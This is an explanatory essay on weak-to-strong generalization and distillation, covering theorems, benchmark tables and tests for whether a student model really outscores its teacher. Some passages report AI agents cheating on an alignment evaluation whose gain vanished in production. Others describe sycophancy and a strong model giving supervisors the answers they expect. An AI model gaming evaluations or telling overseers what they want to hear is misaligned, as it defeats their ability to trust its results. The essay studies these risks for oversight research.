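If a student improves by not copying its teacher's mistakes, how much it disagrees with the teacher should indicate how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for models that predict a number. They measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and disagreement as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

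Let V be the set of functions the student can learn. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The student ends up as the function in V that is closest to the teacher.
- V is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V.
- V contains the truth.

Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

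To prove this, write w for the teacher's prediction, s for the student's, f for the truth and E for the average over all inputs. Since w − f = (w − s) + (s − f), squaring and averaging gives

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2·E[(w − s)(s − f)].

The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the disagreement and the student's error. The theorem therefore holds as long as the last term isn't negative.

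Now move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, to s + λ(f − s). This function is a weighted average of s and f, so it is in V. Its squared distance from the teacher is

E(w − s)² + 2λ·E[(w − s)(s − f)] + λ²·E(s − f)².

If the middle term were negative, it would outweigh the last term for a small enough λ, because the last term shrinks with the square of λ. The new function would then be closer to the teacher than s is, which is impossible because s is the closest function in V. So the middle term can't be negative. Geometrically, s is the projection of w onto V, and the result is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

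If V consists of all linear functions of the student's features, the same argument also works for a small step away from the truth, so the term must be exactly zero and the gain equals the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain nearly equaled the disagreement in simulations and closely followed it when models predicted properties of molecules.

Suppose two molecules are equally soluble, and the teacher overestimates one by 3 units and the other by 1. The student's features don't distinguish between the molecules, so its closest match to the teacher overestimates both by 2. The teacher's mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the disagreement between teacher and student is 1, and the student's error is 4. The student has removed the false difference between the molecules but still overestimates both. Its prior knowledge is that its features fit the truth better than they fit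 the teacher's mistakes.

### Where the theorem fails

Now suppose the teacher's predictions are correct, and the molecules do differ by 2 units. The student still can't tell them apart, so V no longer contains the truth. The teacher's error is 0 and the disagreement is still 1. The formula would give the student an error of −1, but its actual error is 1, so it does worse than the teacher by the full amount of the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they had the stronger model label data for the weaker one.

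They also prove a version for a student that can almost represent the truth and learns from a limited number of examples. This version adds error terms to the bound, and these can be large. On one set of molecules, the teacher's error minus the disagreement was −0.89. An error can't be negative, and the student's was 1.39.

Without convexity, the student can even do worse than its teacher. For example, if the student can only output 0 or 1, the truth is 0 and the teacher outputs 0.6, the student will choose 1 because it is closer to 0.6. The teacher's error is 0.36 and the disagreement is 0.16, so the formula would limit the student's error to 0.20, but its actual error is 1. This may be uncommon in practice, since the relationship still held when Charikar and colleagues tested three kinds of non-convex model.

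The theorem also doesn't apply to accuracy. If a student disagrees with its teacher on 12% of yes/no questions, its accuracy could be anywhere from 12 points lower to 12 points higher than the teacher's. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification measured by cross-entropy. Lower cross-entropy usually comes with higher accuracy, but doesn't guarantee it. The paper also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging k models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows.

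### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the structure of the data instead. In their experiment, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule mislabels a positive review that mentions a horrible villain, but it correctly labels some of that review's many close paraphrases. If the student treats similar reviews alike, copying the mistake would make it get those paraphrases wrong too, which would increase its training loss.

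Lang and colleagues call this property of the data expansion and measure it with a number c. If some of the correctly labelled reviews make up a share p of all the correctly labelled ones, their neighbours must include more than a share c·p of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, their bound for each class simplifies to

student's error ≤ disagreement + α · (1 − 1.5c),

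where α is the teacher's error rate and disagreement is the share of labels the student doesn't match.

For negative reviews, α was 11%, c was 0.85 and the disagreement was 12%, so the bound is about 9%, or 5% in a tighter version. The student's error was 4% in the worst of five training runs, well below the teacher's 11%. For positive reviews, α was 33%, c was only 0.50 and the disagreement was 29%, so the bound is 37% and doesn't guarantee an improvement. The same student's worst error on these reviews was 35%, slightly above the teacher's.

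More disagreement between the student and its teacher lowers the bound on the student's error in Charikar and colleagues' theorem but raises it in Lang and colleagues' theorem. Under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, disagreement always moves the student towards the truth, while Lang and colleagues allow for a student that rejects correct labels.

Both accounts depend on how the student represents its inputs. Lang and colleagues' student used SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations. A student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule exactly and score no higher than the rule.

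### Gains without prior knowledge

A student doesn't always need prior knowledge to outperform its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. Neither the teacher nor the student is pretrained, but the student outperforms the teacher because it is larger. Medvedev and colleagues also prove limits on how large this gain can be.

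Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, attribute such gains in linear regression to regularization, as in self-distillation. The student first learns the directions in which its features vary most. It copies the teacher's errors fully in the directions it has learned, but hardly at all in the others. If the task depends only on a few directions that the student learns early, stopping once it has learned them gives it the signal without most of the teacher's noise, while training for longer makes it copy more of that noise.

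This guarantee assumes that the teacher and the student can both represent the task fully. Wu and colleagues also show that if the teacher lacks a feature the task requires, a student that has the feature still doesn't learn to use it properly from the teacher's labels, even with unlimited data. This is because the labels don't reflect that feature.

A large language model may avoid this limit. A linear student sets a separate weight for each feature, so it gives no weight to a feature that doesn't affect the labels. A language model that already has a concept of a positive review may use the whole concept, including aspects the supervisor missed. If so, a weak demonstrator doesn't cap the ability of a student with more prior knowledge, which matters for safety arguments that rely on such a cap.

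### Results with newer models

Later experiments confirm the effect, but the gains from plain imitation can be small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to label text for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, first on text like the training data and then on text from a different source.

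| Test data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 69.74% | 70.23% | 71.33% | 31% |
| Different from the training data | 68.17% | 68.60% | 72.15% | 11% |

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that the student gained about half a point in both cases. PGR was two thirds lower on the unfamiliar text because the ceiling there was further above the supervisor. PGR is also unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. On the familiar text, another method scored 3.5 points below the supervisor, which gives a PGR of −218%.

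*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a modified training method, found larger improvements when the teacher and student were closer in size. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in their chess results but not in their language results.

The largest reported recovery comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which used two of Alibaba's Qwen models on a chat data set. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then worked for five more days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the team as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and an evaluation server.

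The high PGR of 0.97 did not come from imitation alone. The agents could repeatedly test their methods on the server and keep whatever scored best, so information about the correct answers helped select the method. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Anthropic writes in its technical report that the agents also cheated in ways it did not anticipate. The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared in production.

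### Would it work with human supervisors?

People make systematic mistakes, and a student is most likely to copy mistakes of this kind. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives the example of medical labels that are biased towards certain groups of patients. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If raters often reward agreement, a model can fit many of their ratings by learning the simple rule of agreeing with the user.

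*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for a particular class of regression problems, training on biased labels generally doesn't lead to the correct function, even as the amount of data grows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes describing the actual evaluator to the model during training and an ideal evaluator during deployment, so that the model can learn to separate the evaluator's flaws from the task.

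A common objection is that the original experiment makes the problem look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues raise two versions of it themselves. One is that their students had little practice at imitating small models, while a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people will say. Such a model could therefore learn to give the answers its supervisors expect instead of its own best answers.

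They tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This experiment supports the objection, although a real model would have to predict its supervisors' answers instead of reading them.

The other version is that the students had read human-written text about many of the tasks, including correct answers to similar questions. No such text will exist for tasks that people can't do. In reply, Burns and colleagues point to the experiment with photographs. The students there used networks that had learned from images without labels, but they recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge a model has never seen expressed as answers. But people can recognise what is in the photographs, so the result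 may not extend to superhuman knowledge.

Their broader reply is that most earlier alignment research either relied mainly on theory and toy problems or avoided the main difficulty by studying people supervising the models of the day. They present the set-up as a starting point and suggest making it more realistic, for example by having young schoolchildren supervise strong models. They also conclude that ordinary training on human judgments will probably not be enough for superhuman models. The reward modelling results support that conclusion, because this task is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots on human judgments and it had the lowest PGR.

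## Reasoning models that outscore the teachers they were distilled from

A student can also outscore a teacher that is larger and more capable in most respects. In December 2024 Microsoft described phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose training relied heavily on text written by other language models. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write that phi-4 "substantially surpasses" its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. Later methods leave out most of what phi-4's training added to imitation, so it is easier to see why their students outscore their teachers.

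### phi-4 and GPT-4o

The table gives scores in percent. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has exam questions, HumanEval has programming tasks, and SimpleQA has factual questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

| Test | phi-4 after fine-tuning | Final phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
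| MMLU | 82.8 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.7 | 3.0 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 |

GPT-4o did better than phi-4 on 11 of the 13 tests that Abdin and colleagues report. The version of GPQA they used has only 198 questions, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5 points, and phi-4's 5.5-point lead could be luck. Its lead in mathematics has more support, because phi-4 also outscored much larger models on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024. These took place after Microsoft had collected the training data, so leaked questions can't explain that result.

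None of this shows that imitation made phi-4 better than GPT-4o, because its training included a great deal besides the teacher's outputs:

- Web pages, books, academic papers and similar sources made up 25% of the pretraining data. Another 20% was code, some of it written by people.
- Microsoft collected tens of millions of problems and solutions written by people.
- Where a collected question had no reliable answer, a model answered it several times and Microsoft used the most common answer. In one collection, it dropped questions on which the answers all agreed or were entirely inconsistent.
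- Microsoft ran the generated programs and checked them against tests.
- For fine-tuning, a language model chose the best of several answers to each prompt.
- The first round of preference training used known correct answers.
- The second round used about 850,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, with GPT-4o as the judge.
- A private set of test questions guided the choice of data and training settings.

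The majority votes are denoising, since they use only the models' own answers. The program tests and the known answers are outside signals.

The first round of preference training targeted single tokens. Microsoft had the model finish a solution many times from various points in it, and used the share of correct answers to estimate the chance of success at each point. Some tokens changed that chance sharply. In one example, GPT-4o began with a 31% chance of solving a problem, and a few words each raised or lowered it by at least 20 points. Microsoft then trained phi-4 to prefer a token that raised the chance over one that lowered it at the same point. It built about 250,000 such pairs, nearly all from questions with known answers.

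On GPQA, phi-4 was 3.3 points behind GPT-4o before preference training. The first round of that training raised its score to 53.6% and the second to 56.1%. On MATH, it was already 2.5 points ahead after fine-tuning, but by then it had learned from the human-written problems, the majority votes and the selected answers. Abdin and colleagues say their methods "go beyond distillation", which seems right.

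### What a filter adds

Discarding wrong answers changes the distribution that the student copies. Suppose the teacher gives answer y with probability P(y), and s(y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. After filtering, the student trains on

P(y | correct) = P(y) · s(y) / Σ P(z) · s(z), summed over all answers z.

If the teacher answers a question correctly 30% of the time and the filter keeps only correct answers, the training data for that question are all correct. A student that imitated those data perfectly would get every training question right, except any the teacher never solved. Researchers have to measure how far the improvement extends to new questions.

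*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that isolates this effect. The comparison used four mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Each model answered training problems, a program checked the answers, and the model then trained on its own correct ones, so the student began as a copy of the model that wrote its examples. The average score on mathematics tests rose by 1.8 to 3.5 points for three of the models and by 13.1 points, from 37.6% to 50.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Unlike the self-distillation on unfiltered samples, this training had an outside signal at every step.

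The filter may have selected for format and length as well as correctness. It discards a right answer if the checker can't find it in the expected place or if the model doesn't finish within the length limit, so the student also learns to write answers that the checker can read.

### Ten examples with wrong answers

Format alone can greatly change a score, even on a test with known answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on ten examples per test. Its official chat version wrote the solutions, which the researchers then damaged in various ways. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

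| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Step-by-step solutions, correct answers | 64.0% |
| Step-by-step solutions, incorrect answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Solutions that belong to other problems | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

The model can hardly have learned mathematics from ten solutions with wrong answers. It must already have been able to solve many of these problems, and it learned from the examples what form a solution should take. The choice of examples mattered little. Across five random sets of ten, the standard deviation of the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was only 0.6 points.

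The gain could come from two effects. A model that puts its answer where the checker looks gets credit for problems it could already solve, which improves only its score. Writing out its steps may also help it solve more problems, which is a real improvement. The last row suggests that the second effect is large, because the model did far worse when it learned to give only a final answer, even though such an answer is easy to check. The content of the solutions also mattered, since training on solutions to other problems lowered the score on MATH500 from 54.2% to 48.4%.

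The scoring effect can also be large. Abdin and colleagues measured a score of 66.3% on MATH for Meta's Llama 3.3, while Meta reports 77%. They suggest that a strict format requirement explains the difference. Such an effect could put a student ahead of a teacher that is better at mathematics. If a teacher solves 80% of the problems but the checker can't read 10% of its correct answers, it scores 72%. A student that solves 75% scores about 74% if the checker can't read 1% of its correct answers.

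### The student writes and the teacher grades

In plain distillation, as with autopilots cloned from pilots, the student learns only from situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an early mistake in a long solution, it may have no example of how to continue. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the solutions and the teacher grade them.

The grade for a token is

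ln P(token) − ln Q(token),

where P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the student gives it 30%, the grade is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student 40%, the grade is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. The grades don't depend on whether the solution is correct.

This changes what the training minimises. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, but the result depends on which of the two comes first:

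forward KL = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

reverse KL = Σ Q(y) · ln[Q(y)/P(y)].

Training on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence, because the cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. The forward KL is large if the student rarely writes something that the teacher often writes, so the student has to cover everything the teacher does. On-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL, which is averaged over the student's own outputs. The reverse KL is large if the student often writes something the teacher would rarely write, but the penalty for leaving out some of the teacher's methods is small.

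Suppose a solution has two steps, and each step can use method A or method B. The teacher uses A for both steps 60% of the time and B for both 38% of the time. It mixes them 2% of the time, half in each order. The student is too simple to take its first step into account when choosing the second. The table shows the best such student under each measure.

| | A for both steps | B for both steps | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
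|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Student with the lowest forward KL | 37% | 15% | 48% | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Student with the lowest reverse KL | 96% | 0.04% | 4% | 2.35 | 0.48 |

At each step, the forward student uses each method about as often as the teacher does, so it mixes the two nearly half the time. The reverse student settles on the teacher's more common method. If only A leads to the right answer, the teacher scores 60%, the forward student 37% and the reverse student 96%. If only B does, the reverse student scores almost nothing. As with low-temperature play in chess, concentrating on the teacher's most common choice helps when that choice is right.

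A student flexible enough to match the teacher exactly would bring both measures to zero and score the same as the teacher, so concentration depends on some limit in the student or its training. This may be why plain on-policy distillation seldom produces a student that clearly outscores its teacher. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics and programming experiments, the student's average tied the teacher's once but never exceeded it.

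Concentration probably matters more for diffusion models, which produce many tokens at once and refine them over a series of steps. Like the student in the example, they generate the tokens within each step independently. The distilled image generator in *Beyond Single Tokens* reached an FID of 3.5 in 64 steps, while its teacher reached 6.4 in 1,024 steps. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better. The distilled text generator's samples were slightly less varied than its teacher's, which is consistent with concentration, although the paper doesn't test that explanation separately.

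### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed on-policy distillation so that its target lies beyond the teacher. Their method, ExOPD, uses a third model called the reference. In their main experiment, the student and the reference both start as Qwen3-4B. The teacher is the same model after further training with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

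Write R for the reference's probabilities. The grade in plain on-policy distillation can be split into two parts:

ln P − ln Q = (ln P − ln R) − (ln Q − ln R).

The first part rewards the student for changes that the teacher made to the reference. The second penalises the student for moving away from the reference. In plain distillation the two have equal weight, and they balance when the student matches the teacher. ExOPD multiplies the first part by a number λ greater than 1, usually 1.25. The balance then shifts to

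Q(y) proportional to P(y) · [P(y)/R(y)]^(λ − 1),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The student copies the teacher and then goes a little further in the direction the teacher had already moved.

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and a single wrong answer 90% of the time. Reward training raises the teacher's probability of giving the right answer to 30%. With λ at 1.25, the target weights are 0.3 × 3^0.25 = 0.395 for the right answer and 0.7 × 0.78^0.25 = 0.657 for the wrong one. These rescale to probabilities of 38% and 62%. Lowering the teacher's temperature to 0.8 would instead reduce the right answer to 26%, because it is still the less likely of the two. Extrapolation can therefore strengthen a correct answer that would lose a majority vote, but it would also strengthen a wrong answer that had become more common during the teacher's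 training.

Sampling at a low temperature is a special case of the formula, in which the reference gives all answers the same probability. The formula then reduces to P(y)^λ, and a λ of 1.25 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.8.

On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the teacher averaged 46.0%, a student trained by plain distillation 46.5%, and a student trained with ExOPD 48.0%. On three programming tests, the averages were 61.2%, 60.8% and 62.1%, in the same order. A single ExOPD student trained on both the mathematics and programming teachers also beat each teacher in its own subject, scoring 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming. Plain distillation had already combined most of the teachers' skills in one student, and extrapolation put it ahead of both teachers.

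Part of the student's lead in mathematics existed because the teacher's reward training was unfinished. After 1,200 training steps instead of 500, the teacher scored 51.9%, well above the first ExOPD student. A new student trained on this better teacher scored 52.2%, a lead of only 0.3 points. In programming, the lead was still 1.2 points. The researchers chose λ = 1.25 after comparing several values on the same tests. At 1.5, training could become unstable, and they suspect that the student was exploiting tokens with misleadingly large ratios. Answers also became longer as λ increased.

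Chen and colleagues used 1.25 without tuning it and got a similar result. They copied each mixture-of-experts model and made all of the copy's experts active for every token. This damaged the copy because so many experts had never been active together, so the researchers first repaired it by on-policy distillation from the original. They then improved it with rewards for correct answers and used it to teach the original. The table gives average scores on mathematics tests for three ways of teaching.

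| Model | Teacher | Student trained on the teacher's correct solutions | Plain on-policy student | ExOPD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.3% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3% | 34.4% | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2% | 55.9% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 59.8% |

The first two kinds of student trail their teachers everywhere. Filtering didn't make up for what the students lost in copying. The ExOPD students are ahead in all four rows, though by only 0.1 points in the last. In programming, they lead three of the four teachers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger teacher leaves the student more room to explore. The comparison with plain distillation points to a simpler cause, the training method, because both students had the same teacher and starting model, but only the one trained with plain distillation scored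 below the teacher.

Extrapolation should work best when the teacher differs from the reference mainly in what training on rewards changed. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that results improved when they used the teacher's earlier version as the reference for a smaller student. The method could lower scores when the teacher came from another developer and the reference was the student's starting point. In Fang and colleagues' *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, a small Qwen3 student of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B averaged 50.7% with plain on-policy distillation and 44.4% with ExOPD.

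Plain on-policy distillation is still imitation because a perfect student would copy its teacher exactly, whereas ExOPD is not because it gives the student a different target. In the example above, a student that matched this target perfectly would answer correctly 38% of the time, compared with 30% for its teacher, a total variation distance of about 0.08. The developer needs no answer key at this stage, but the student still receives information about correct answers through the ratio P/R. This ratio reflects what the rewards changed, and ExOPD trains the student to amplify that change.

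### An 8-billion-parameter student and its 30-billion-parameter teacher

The November 2026 result of 76.11% against 73.82% came from a method that departs from imitation in another way. Fang and colleagues compare the student with its own base model, the version that existed before its developer trained it to follow instructions and reason. For each token the student writes, they compute how much more likely that earlier training had made it. This difference sets the strength of the update, and the teacher decides only whether the update happens. If the teacher's grade has the same sign as the difference, the student moves further in that direction. If the signs disagree, nothing changes. (Both quantities are measured relative to their average over the tokens the student might have written.)

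Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 20%, the student 40% and the teacher 50%. Ignoring the averages, plain on-policy distillation would push the token up with a strength of ln(50/40) = 0.22, and the new method with a strength of ln(40/20) = 0.69. If the student overshoots and gives the token 60%, plain distillation pulls it back down. In the new method the teacher can only stop the push, so nothing makes the student end up as a copy of the teacher.

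Fang and colleagues designed their method because much of the training in plain distillation goes toward style. Tokens such as headings and "let's" received grades 3.5 times as large on average as mathematical tokens. Their method lowers the ratio only to 3.1 in the initial student, so the reduced emphasis on style probably isn't the main reason it works better.

The student's earlier training is a more likely source. The method made words such as "suppose", "try" and "strategy" more common, which suggests that the student had already learned ways of approaching a problem and that the method strengthened them. Qwen3-8B also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Fang and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off, and it started at 37.03%. Some of the gain may come from the student using abilities with thinking off that it already had with thinking on.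 Testing the original student with thinking on would help to show how much. The distillation used no reward for correct answers, but any that Alibaba had used earlier could still affect the result through the difference between student and base.

The teacher was still essential. In a smaller version of the experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter student without the teacher's veto gave answers of about six tokens and scored zero on every test. With the veto, the student's choices became more concentrated than after plain distillation, so some denoising may also have contributed.

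The student's lead over its teacher is less certain than its lead of more than 10 points over the plain student. It is an average of six tests, four of which have only 30 questions. If p is the score on a test with n questions, the standard error of the average is at most

(1/6) · √(Σ p(1 − p)/n), summed over the six tests.

This calculation gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the student's score and 2.9 for the teacher's, nearly all of it from the four small tests. The standard error of the difference is 4.0 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated and 2.9 if their correlation is 0.5, both larger than the student's 2.3-point lead. Drawing 16 answers per question reduces the error from random answers to about 1 point at most, so the student probably did better on these particular tests, but that doesn't mean it would do better on a new set of competitions. Yang, Huang and colleagues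 left the AIME and AMC out of their study because scores on such small tests vary too much.

The student's lead also depends on which comparison is used. Fang and colleagues tried five teacher-student pairs, and only this student beat its teacher on average. It scored higher on four of the six tests and lower on the 2026 AIME and MATH500. On the AIME, the only competition of the six held after both models were released, the teacher scored 72.3% and the student 67.5%. On MATH500, the student trailed by 2 points. That test has 500 of the 660 questions but counts for only a sixth of the average. If every question had counted equally, the teacher would have led by 89.8% to 89.0%.

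## How to tell the explanations apart

The 8-billion-parameter student's lead over its teacher depends on how one averages six tests, but the chess model's lead over beginners is far too large for such a choice to matter. The table lists the eight cases, with one comparison for each.

| Demonstrator and imitator | Scorer | Gap | Best-supported explanation | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
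| Clinical psychologists and regression formulas | Actual diagnoses | Validity of 0.31 against 0.28 | Denoising, helped by the formula's simple form | How large the gain is for experts |
| Chess players rated up to 1000 and a ChessFormer | Games against Stockfish | At least 450 rating points | Denoising, through a vote among players | Why the gain disappears for players rated up to 1500 |
| 100 simulated experts and GPT-2 | Known facts of an invented world | Over 60 points | Denoising here, pooling in related experiments | Whether real people's errors scatter enough |
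| Image networks and students of the same design | Labelled photographs | 0.9 points on average | Regularization | Whether a better-tuned teacher would catch up |
| text-davinci-003 and Alpaca | Five people's preferences | 90 wins to 89 | Chance and easy prompts | How much style helped |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Magpie student | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate of 50.8%, or 49.3% with length control | Chance and length | Whether other features of style hide a deficit |
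| Small models and larger ones from the GPT-4 family | Correct labels | Often over half the distance to the student's ceiling on language tasks | Prior knowledge | Whether human supervisors would get the same result |
| A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model and an 8-billion-parameter student | Six mathematics tests | 2.3 points | Chance | Whether the lead would recur in new competitions |

The large gaps all come from games or tests with known answers, and in each of those cases the imitator either learned from many demonstrators or was already the more capable model. Neither case that relied on preferences shows a reliable lead. A developer whose student outscores its teacher should therefore check that the lead is real before trying to explain it. Checking also takes less work, since it mostly requires no new training.

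### Is the student really better?

The simplest check is to run both models again. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) scored one unchanged model three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME and got 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%, so two runs of the same model can differ by almost 7 points. If the student's lead disappears over many repeats, it was luck in the sampling. If the lead remains on the old questions but not on questions written after both models finished training, the student was either lucky with the old set or had some knowledge of it. Distillation can pass on such knowledge. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji got a tiny two-layer language model to score as much as 75% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by passing on knowledge of the test through training steps that looked legitimate.

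If the scores came from a judge, both models should also answer questions that have known answers and are as similar as possible to the judged prompts. If the imitator leads only when the judge scores the answers, its lead probably comes from the form of its answers or from the judge's biases. Human raters scored models trained to imitate ChatGPT about as highly as ChatGPT, but those models failed this check.

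When a request has no correct answer, the judge itself needs testing. One test is to compare only pairs of answers of similar length. If the student's lead disappears, length was responsible, but the longer answers may have been better because they contained more, so it also helps to count the errors in both models' answers. Another test is to use a different judge, preferably from a developer that supplied neither the teacher nor any model that filtered the training data. If the lead reverses, it depended on the first judge's preferences. If it persists, that is only modest evidence that the student is better, because current judges share many biases.

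### Where did the gain come from?

The next test is to run teacher and student at the same temperature. If they then score the same, the student's advantage was denoising from its lower temperature, and the developer could have got the same gain without training by lowering the teacher's temperature. It is best to try several temperatures on questions that don't count towards the final score.

Comparing the two models at the same settings can still be unfair, because training can build a low temperature into the student's probabilities. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes how to detect this by plotting the logarithms of the student's token probabilities against those of the model it started from. Suppose the starting model gives three tokens 50%, 25% and 25%, and the student gives them 67%, 17% and 17%. The first token was twice as likely as each of the others and is now four times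 as likely, so the difference between the logarithms has doubled. The plot is a line with a slope of 2, as it would be if the temperature had been halved. A slope of 1 means that the student absorbed no sharpening. But a student can improve without becoming sharper. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most students that predicted text better after distillation had become less confident.

A majority vote tests for denoising more directly. The teacher answers each question perhaps 64 times, and only its most common answer is scored. If the teacher then matches the student's score, denoising is enough to explain the student's lead. If the student still scores higher, it gets some questions right on which the teacher's most common answer is wrong, so it must have gained something else. Voting doesn't help with a classifier that gives the same answer every time it sees a given question, but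 averaging the outputs of several separately trained copies of the teacher can be used instead.

A control student shows how much the teacher contributed. It has the same design, starting point and amount of training as the real student, but it learns from true labels, its own outputs or deliberately damaged answers. If it does as well as the real student, the gain came from the student's prior knowledge, the training format or, if it used them, the true labels. The mathematics model trained on ten solutions with wrong answers was one such control.

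Checking what the student could do before training also helps. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted 200 problems by whether the student, the teacher, both or neither could solve them at least once in four attempts. The student could solve only four problems that the teacher couldn't. Such a student has little prior knowledge that its teacher lacks, though it could still beat the teacher by being more reliable on problems that both can solve.

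To find an outside signal, the developer retrains the student without filters or rewards. The developer should also check less obvious sources, such as the choice of checkpoint and the teacher's earlier training. If the lead disappears when a signal is removed, that signal was necessary, but results can differ between students. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examined a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the student's own model with a worked solution in its prompt. Without the solution, a 1.7-billion-parameter student kept a substantial part of its gain, perhaps because its teacher ran in thinking mode and the student did not. A 4-billion-parameter student, whose teacher had no such advantage, ended up below its starting score. A solution to a different problem also helped the larger student, so its gain didn't come only from learning the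 right answers.

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), students gained about as much from training problems their teachers got wrong as from those the teachers got right. Removing a filter for correct answers might therefore change little even if a reward shaped the teacher earlier, since the teacher's probabilities can still reflect that reward.

The last test is to vary the number of demonstrators while keeping the amount of data constant. If the gain grows with their number, it comes either from pooling, where the student learns each subject from the people who know it, or from a vote among the demonstrators. A gain from pooling persists when the student runs at temperature 1, but a gain from voting does not, because voting needs a low temperature.

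None of these tests isolates regularization. The best check is to tune the teacher's own regularization more carefully and see whether it catches up.

### Dividing a gap of six points

Suppose a student model scores 76% on a mathematics test and its teacher scores 70%. The student used greedy decoding, the teacher ran at temperature 1, and the developer had removed wrong solutions from the student's training data. On a very large set of new questions, the student scores 75% and the teacher 70%, so one point of the original six-point gap was due to luck or leaked questions. The developer then trains another student without the filter and tests all three models both with greedy decoding and at temperature 1.

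| | Temperature 1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 73% |
| Student, unfiltered data | 71% | 74% |
| Student, filtered data | 74% | 75% |

If the developer first runs the student at temperature 1 and then removes the filter, the student's score drops from 75% to 74% and then to 71%. Temperature seems to account for one point and the filter for three. If the developer removes the filter first, the filter seems to account for one point and temperature for three. In both cases, the student still leads the teacher by one point. Prior knowledge may explain that lead, and the developer could test this with a control student.

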